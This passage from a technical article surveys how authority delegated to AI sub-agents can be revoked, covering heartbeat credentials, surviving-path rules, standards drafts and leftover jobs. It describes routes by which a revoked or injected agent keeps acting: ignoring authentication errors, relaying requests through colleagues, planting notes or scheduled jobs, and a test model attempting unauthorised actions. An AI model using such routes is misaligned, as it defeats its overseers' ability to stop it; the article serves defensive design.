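| Gateway that checks its own record on every call | none | no new calls | no new calls |

These figures are for one agent. If the planner's 1,110 sub-agents all held one-hour tokens, they could make up to 666,000 calls after the planner tried to stop them.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends limiting how many operations an agent can perform instead of how long its authority lasts. As with cached checks, this mainly helps against fast scripts.

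### Renewing access with heartbeats

Deochake's Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials (HBHC) scheme makes very short lifetimes practical. Every ten seconds, each parent signs a short message called a *heartbeat* for all its children. A child attaches the latest heartbeat to each request and adds its own signature. The service that receives the request checks both signatures with stored public keys and uses its own clock to check the heartbeat's age, so it doesn't have to contact a central server.

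The delay depends on how HBHC numbers heartbeats. HBHC divides time into ten-second intervals and gives each heartbeat the number of its interval. A service accepts a heartbeat during its own interval and the next three. Children therefore keep access for 40 seconds if their parent stops immediately after sending a heartbeat, and for 30 seconds if it stops just before the next one is due. Deochake measured a delay of 39.2 seconds. A slow clock on the service can lengthen the delay, and a fast one shortens it.

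In a deeper hierarchy, the service has to check a heartbeat for each layer. If it checked only the immediate parent's, a coder that kept sending heartbeats could keep the tester running after the planner had stopped. Deochake tested a team of 49 agents in four layers with a limit of 20 seconds. After the top agent stopped, the other 48 lost access within 16 seconds, and the bottom layer lasted no longer than the layers above it. In a smaller test with three layers and a limit of 8 seconds, the lowest agent lost access after 8.16 seconds, which Deochake counts as a pass.

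Another test used five workers running on GPT-4o-mini. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 more tool calls in the 45 seconds after their orchestrator stopped, and they could have continued for most of an hour. With HBHC, they made 48 calls in about 12 seconds and then none. Another worker, which had received a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors, kept calling the service after its access had lapsed, and the service refused all ten calls.

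HBHC added 0.71% to the time the agents took to complete five programming tasks. Each heartbeat is 168 bytes, so sending one to each of 1,110 sub-agents every ten seconds would use about 19 KB a second. Deochake ran the prototype on a single workstation and only simulated the delays of a wider network.

The main risk is cutting off agents that are working properly. If no heartbeats arrive for 40 seconds, the whole team stops. In a simulation that lost 10% of heartbeats, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. Sending three heartbeats in advance reduced this to 0.01%. But the advance heartbeats also give children another 30 seconds after their parent stops, which raises the longest delay to 70 seconds.

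In HBHC, a parent also can't reliably cut off only one child, because all its children receive the same heartbeat. If the planner stopped sending heartbeats to the coder, the coder could use a copy from another of the planner's sub-agents, and its request would still pass every check. The planner could prevent this by signing a separate heartbeat for each child that includes the child's name.

HBHC also cannot withdraw access by stopping heartbeats if an attacker has stolen the parent's signing key and keeps producing them. Someone would then have to tell every service to reject the key, so Deochake recommends keeping it in secure hardware.

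### How the designs compare with the kernels

| Source | What the system records | Where it checks | Who can withdraw access | Closest earlier mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenach and colleagues | tree of agents and their grants | the program that runs the agents | the parent or a person | seL4's derivation tree |
| *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* | all ancestors of each generation | a broker, before each protected action | whoever may add to the revoked list | a chain of forwarders, plus marking |
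| Santos-Grueiro | separate grants with epochs | a monitor, before each tool call | trusted events, including a person's decision | EROS allocation counts |
| Muruaga | chain of agents, limits and past actions | a gateway, before each action | nobody before expiry | Redell's chains, which combine limits |
| Deochake | no list of descendants | each service | the parent, or whoever can stop it | none in seL4, KeyKOS or EROS |

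HBHC is most useful where services can't reach a central record. A tool gateway handles every call anyway, so it can refuse the coder's next call instead of waiting up to 40 seconds. It also tracks which handles exist, whereas a planner that relies on expiry can't look up who still has access.

### Standards for delegated authority

Standards bodies have made more progress on identifying agents than on revoking the authority agents pass on. In 2025, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* called revocation "largely unsolved" for tokens that an agent can narrow and pass on without contacting the issuer. The issuer has no record of those transfers, so it can't tell which tokens to cancel when a user withdraws the first agent's access.

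The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is one partial remedy. Services use this protocol to notify one another of security events, including revocations, almost immediately. A related working group is writing requirements for ending sessions reliably. But a message about the coder's token doesn't identify the tester's token, and Liu and colleagues found that a gateway that misses the message keeps letting calls through.

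The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has several relevant drafts. One of them, Transaction Tokens for Agents, passes information about the user, the acting agent and the context along a chain of calls. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that this draft doesn't specify a running balance for shared budgets. Another draft, on authentication and authorization for AI agents, has authors from companies including AWS and OpenAI. According to Deochake, both drafts rely on an authorization server that services can reach over the network.

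Liu and colleagues also cite a February 2026 draft for Global Token Revocation in OAuth. The draft covers cancelling all of a user's tokens at once, which would cut off the reviewer as well as the coder in the repository example.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published a finished standard for revoking individual credentials, the Bitstring Status List, in May 2025. An issuer publishes a string of bits, one for each credential, and changes a credential's bit to revoke it. Services must download the string to see the change. To revoke a credential and all its descendants, the issuer would need to know each descendant's position in the string, or services would have to check the bits of every ancestor of each credential they receive. Both methods require a record of who derived each credential and from whom.

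## When does revoking a subtree remove too much or too little?

Revoking a subtree gives the right result only if every agent in it depends entirely on the revoked handle and has no other way to reach the resource. If an agent also works for someone else, revocation can take away access it should keep. An agent may also still reach the resource after revocation, through a job it left running at an outside service or by asking another agent for help.

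### One worker with two parents

Suppose the coder and the reviewer share one tester. The tester gets handle T from the coder and handle U from the reviewer. It then starts a helper to collect test files and derives the helper's handle, H, from T:

```
repository (G)
├── planner (P)
│   └── coder (C)
│       └── tester (T)
│           └── helper (H)
└── reviewer (R)
    └── tester (U)
```

If the planner revokes C, the gateway also refuses T and H. The tester can still use U to work for the reviewer, because the tree records handles rather than agents. But the helper loses access, even if U allows the same reading. It would have kept access if the tester had derived H from U instead.

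*VERA* proposes a rule for such cases. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path of delegations leads to it from a trusted starting point, called a *root*. Let reach(*G*) be all the agents that such paths reach in the delegation graph *G*. If someone withdraws a delegation *e*, the agents that should lose authority are

reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*),

which are exactly the agents whose every path used *e*. In the example, paths from the gateway reach all five agents. Without the planner's delegation to the coder, they still reach everyone except the coder, so only the coder loses access.

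| Rule when the planner cuts off the coder | Coder | Tester | Helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke every agent below the coder | loses access | loses access | loses access |
| Revoke every handle below C | loses access | keeps U | loses access |
| Keep any agent with a surviving path | loses access | keeps access | keeps access |

To apply the third rule, the gateway would list both T and U as parents of H and accept a call if at least one path to G is live and permits it. It has to judge each path as a whole, so if the coder's path allowed writing and the reviewer's allows only reading, the helper can only read once the coder's path is revoked.

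The gateway has to trace paths from a root, not just count live parents. If the coder and the tester had each given the other a handle, each would still have a live parent after the planner cut off the coder, although no path from the gateway reached either of them.

### Withdrawing several delegations at once

Suppose the tester is leaking files, and the coder and the reviewer both withdraw its access at the same moment. If the gateway checks the two requests separately, it finds each time that the tester still has access through the other path. Both checks return an empty list of agents to revoke, so the tester keeps its access. To revoke it, the gateway has to remove both delegations from the graph before tracing the paths.

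*VERA* measured this mistake in random graphs with many shared agents. Across 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawn delegations, combining the separate answers for each delegation missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. A gateway that checks paths at every call avoids the mistake because it uses the current graph.

### How *VERA* performed

The main test used LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. The researchers ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each and recorded who delegated what to whom. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one parent. They then replayed the records, withdrew one delegation at a time and compared several rules:

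| Rule | Correct result in 1,960 withdrawals | Shared agents kept in 320 cases with a second parent |
|---|---|---|
| Keep any agent with a surviving path | 100% | 320 |
| Revoke everything below | 35.7% | 0 |
| Revoke everything below, within one organisation's records | 49.0% | not reported |

The first row has a perfect score because the test defines the correct result by that row's rule. Revoking everything below removed the shared agent every time. The rule that used only one organisation's records missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have extended to another organisation.

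These workflows were controlled examples, so the percentages don't measure how often real revocations go wrong. The researchers also extracted 47 workflow graphs from 28 public LangGraph applications, and 31 of the graphs contained a step with more than one parent. Sharing therefore seems common, although a link between steps does not always transfer authority. Many of the graphs contained loops, which left only 18 for testing the rule.

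Working out which agents to revoke took about 2 milliseconds for 2,000 agents. Proving the result to another organisation took 464 milliseconds, mostly for checking signatures. The proof is necessary because a dishonest issuer could leave out a surviving delegation to make an agent look cut off. Each agent's organisation signs a complete list of the delegations the agent has accepted, and the checker rejected all 40 forged proofs that omitted a delegation. A single gateway that holds the whole graph doesn't need these proofs.

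### When the only path runs through a bad agent

A surviving-path rule doesn't help if the tester and the helper do useful work but depend only on the coder. Karp (2022) raised this problem in a mailing-list post, *Question about a capability pattern*. A vice-president delegates access to a manager, who passes it on to the staff. When the manager leaves, revoking all access below the manager disrupts the department, but letting the staff keep their access might also preserve access for a "sock puppet", a false identity the manager set up to keep access.

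Pierre Thierry replied that if staff could easily get their access back, so could the sock puppet. He suggested checking each recipient while the manager is still there. Those who pass would move into a revocable group of their own, and the rest would lose access along with the manager.

The planner could do the same by giving a trusted tester a new handle directly below P before revoking C. But the coder wrote the tester's instructions, so if the coder followed a malicious instruction, it may have passed that instruction on. A sub-agent is also much easier to replace than a department. It is usually safer to revoke the whole subtree and start a new tester.

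### Why a list of current access is not enough

A gateway that saves space by storing only who can currently reach what can't always revoke access correctly. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows why with an example in which an organisation authorises a manager agent, which authorises a second agent to export data. In another version, the organisation has also authorised the second agent directly. The agents have the same access in both versions, but if the organisation withdraws the manager's access, the export must stop in the first version and can go ahead in the second.

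The number of such hidden differences grows quickly. If the root authorises agent 1, agent 1 authorises agent 2, and so on up to agent *N*, the root or any agent can also directly authorise agents more than one step down the chain. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible shortcuts, and none of them changes who can reach whom. But if someone later revokes every other delegation to an agent, it keeps access only if the shortcut exists. With ten agents, the 45 possible shortcuts can be combined into about 35 trillion different graphs that look the same in a list of current access.

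Choi and colleagues also calculated how much information a system must store. Without revocation, one bit per agent for each right is enough. With revocation, if any agent may authorise any other, the storage needed grows with the square of the number of agents. For the earlier team of a planner and 1,110 sub-agents, that is at most about 154 KB per right, compared with roughly 1.4 KB if each agent can have only one parent. Real records need more space for identifiers and restrictions, but storage is still not a reason to forbid shared agents.

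The gateway should keep this record itself, because language models often lose the details that matter. In one test, models updated a short memory as permissions changed, then answered pairs of matching questions whose correct answers were opposite. Qwen3.6 got both answers right in 57 of 96 pairs from its own memory and in 94 from an exact record. Gemma 4 got 61 and 88. In another test, GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right from the full history but none from a short summary, because the summary was identical for both questions in every pair.

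The tests used artificial cases and few models, but they also illustrate why a gateway should enforce its decisions. Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions in each of two sets of 128 trials. All eight went through when the check was only advisory, and none did when the gateway could block them.

### Work begun for a parent that has lost its authority

*VERA*'s rule determines which agents keep access, but a surviving agent may still be working for the parent that lost its authority. Zhu and Wang give a counterexample in which two roots, A and B, authorise the same remote worker. While working for A, the worker places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. The controller then cancels the task, revokes A's token and confirms that the local process has exited. All three steps succeed, but the queue has already accepted the message, so the worker can still turn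 the reservation into a real effect.

Revoking the worker would disrupt B's work. But if the worker carries on unchanged, it may finish A's job under cover of B's authority.

Zhu and Wang therefore record every *minimal sufficient set* of roots for each piece of work. Each set is enough to authorise the work, but would not be if any root were removed. For example, if a merge requires either the user alone or the planner and reviewer together, its sets are {user} and {planner, reviewer}. *VERA* handles only cases in which any one parent is enough.

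The record also states which set the work is currently using. If A's authority ends, work that relies on {A} does not switch to {B} automatically. The system has to make a new decision under B's current authority, covering only the rest of the same operation and allowing no wider effects, and switch in a single step. Work that needs {A, B} cannot continue on B's authority alone.

In the repository example, the tester could finish the reviewer's test run. The coder's test run would have to stop unless the gateway allowed it under the reviewer's authority. This rule is stricter than keeping any agent with a surviving path, and it fits sub-agents better because one agent may be doing several jobs for different people.

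A prototype produced the expected outcome, set in advance, in all 17 test cases. In one case, work moved correctly from root A to root B. In another, the system refused an action that needed both roots but presented only B. A separately written checker agreed on all 17 records and rejected 44 altered versions. The altered records had recalculated digital fingerprints, so the checker could reject them only by detecting that the events themselves broke the rules.

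These results show that the prototype follows its rules in the chosen cases and that the checker catches those 44 kinds of error, but not that real services can supply the evidence the protocol needs. The prototype kept its records in a local file, and its "effects" were harmless entries that never reached an outside provider. The proofs cover more situations, but they assume that the system has a complete list of the places where an effect could occur.

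### Asking a colleague who still has access

An agent can also get around revocation by asking someone else to act for it. Miller and Shapiro distinguish *permission*, which lets a program use an object directly, from *authority*, which also includes what it can achieve through others. In their example, Bob has no permission to read a password file, but Alice reads it and sends him the text. Bob then has authority to read the file as long as Alice cooperates.

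After the planner revokes C, the coder can still ask the reviewer to read a file and send back the contents. The gateway receives a valid call from the reviewer. Attenuation limits the damage, since the reviewer cannot write to the repository for the coder. But the coder also reports to the planner, which can write and merge. A final message asking the planner to merge a branch could achieve more than the coder's handle ever allowed.

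Forbidding agents to pass on access does not prevent this. Karp's *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* argues that people who cannot delegate will share their credentials or relay requests instead. In his example, someone is allowed to query and update a database but has reached the maximum depth of delegation. They can't give a half-trusted program a query-only permission, so they may hand over their own credential, which also permits updates. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues that Karp edited, adds that both workarounds hide who was responsible for an action.

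A gateway that ties each handle to one agent's session prevents agents from sharing credentials, but they can still relay requests for each other. The gateway should therefore make deriving a handle easier than relaying, and set any depth limit well above what ordinary tasks need. Agents that cooperate honestly will then mostly appear in the tree. These measures don't stop a revoked agent that is trying to regain access.

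The capability literature's answer is to control who can communicate. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains that in most capability systems, Alice can pass Bob a capability only if she already has a capability to Bob. A system can prevent this by never connecting the two, directly or through others. This fails if a capability is just a string of bits, because anyone who can send text can then send the capability.

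Relaying is harder to stop than passing on a capability because it needs only ordinary data. The coder needs two-way messages to read a file through the reviewer, but only has to send a request to get something written. Even a system that separates capabilities from data must therefore also block the data to stop relaying.

### Agents that share a conversation or a workspace

This answer is logically sound, but it is hard to apply to AI agents that work together. An ordinary program relays requests only if someone has written it to do so. Zhou and Zhang point out that agents decide what to do from text that mixes instructions with outside information. So any text the reviewer reads could work as a request, including a chat message, a code comment or a test report.

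If the coder and the reviewer share a conversation, nothing separates them. A shared workspace separates them only slightly better. The coder could leave a note in its branch before the planner revokes C, and the reviewer might follow it an hour later. Blocking the coder's messages upon revocation would not remove that note.

Confinement works best when it is set up before an agent starts. Miller and Shapiro claim it only for programs that start in an environment their user controls, and they exclude hidden channels such as signals in the timing of events. A new sub-agent can start in such an environment. At the planner's request, the program that runs the agents could start the coder in a separate workspace where it can contact only the planner. Anything the coder sent to others would then have to go through the planner, which could treat the coder's reports as untrusted. The planner can't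 confine the reviewer this way, since the user started it separately, or another company's agent.

Shared workers make confinement harder. In the two-parent example, if the tester keeps its access, the coder may still be able to reach the repository through the tester. If the planner suspects that the coder is malicious, it should have the tester's link to the coder cut, or replace the tester with one that works only for the reviewer. This precaution is usually unnecessary when the planner revokes access only because the coder has finished.

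### What the agent knows and what it left elsewhere

Revocation can't remove what the coder has already read, and Zhu and Wang explicitly exclude this from their protocol's guarantees. For ordinary source code, the gateway can only limit further reading. If the coder read a password or an access key, it may still give access to another service, and someone has to change it there.

Jobs at outside providers are also easy to miss. The coder might have scheduled a nightly build, registered a web address that triggers a deployment or asked a remote agent to continue the work. All of these can run without C. When a tool returns a handle, recording it as a child of C helps, but the provider may have created other jobs or credentials that never passed through the gateway.

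Zhu and Wang set out the evidence that would show each kind of leftover work had lost its authority:

| What the coder left behind | Evidence that it can no longer act | Why the gateway may be unable to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | the issuer rejects it and every token derived from it | the issuer can't list the derived tokens |
| Queued message or scheduled job | the queue blocks jobs from the old grant and accounts for those it accepted | the queue's record has gaps |
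| Task given to a remote agent | the task has ended or is blocked, and so have its own subtasks | the remote agent can't list its subtasks |
| Reservation or prepared operation | the provider confirms the final result or that nothing happened | the provider can't say whether the operation went through |

If a provider can neither list its unfinished work nor block it, the gateway may be unable to tell whether a job is still waiting to run, however much it checks. The protocol then reports the result as indeterminate. A gateway therefore has reason to check what a tool can leave behind before giving an agent a handle to it. If the provider offers no way to find and stop lasting jobs, the gateway could allow only operations that finish within the call, or require the user's approval for the rest.
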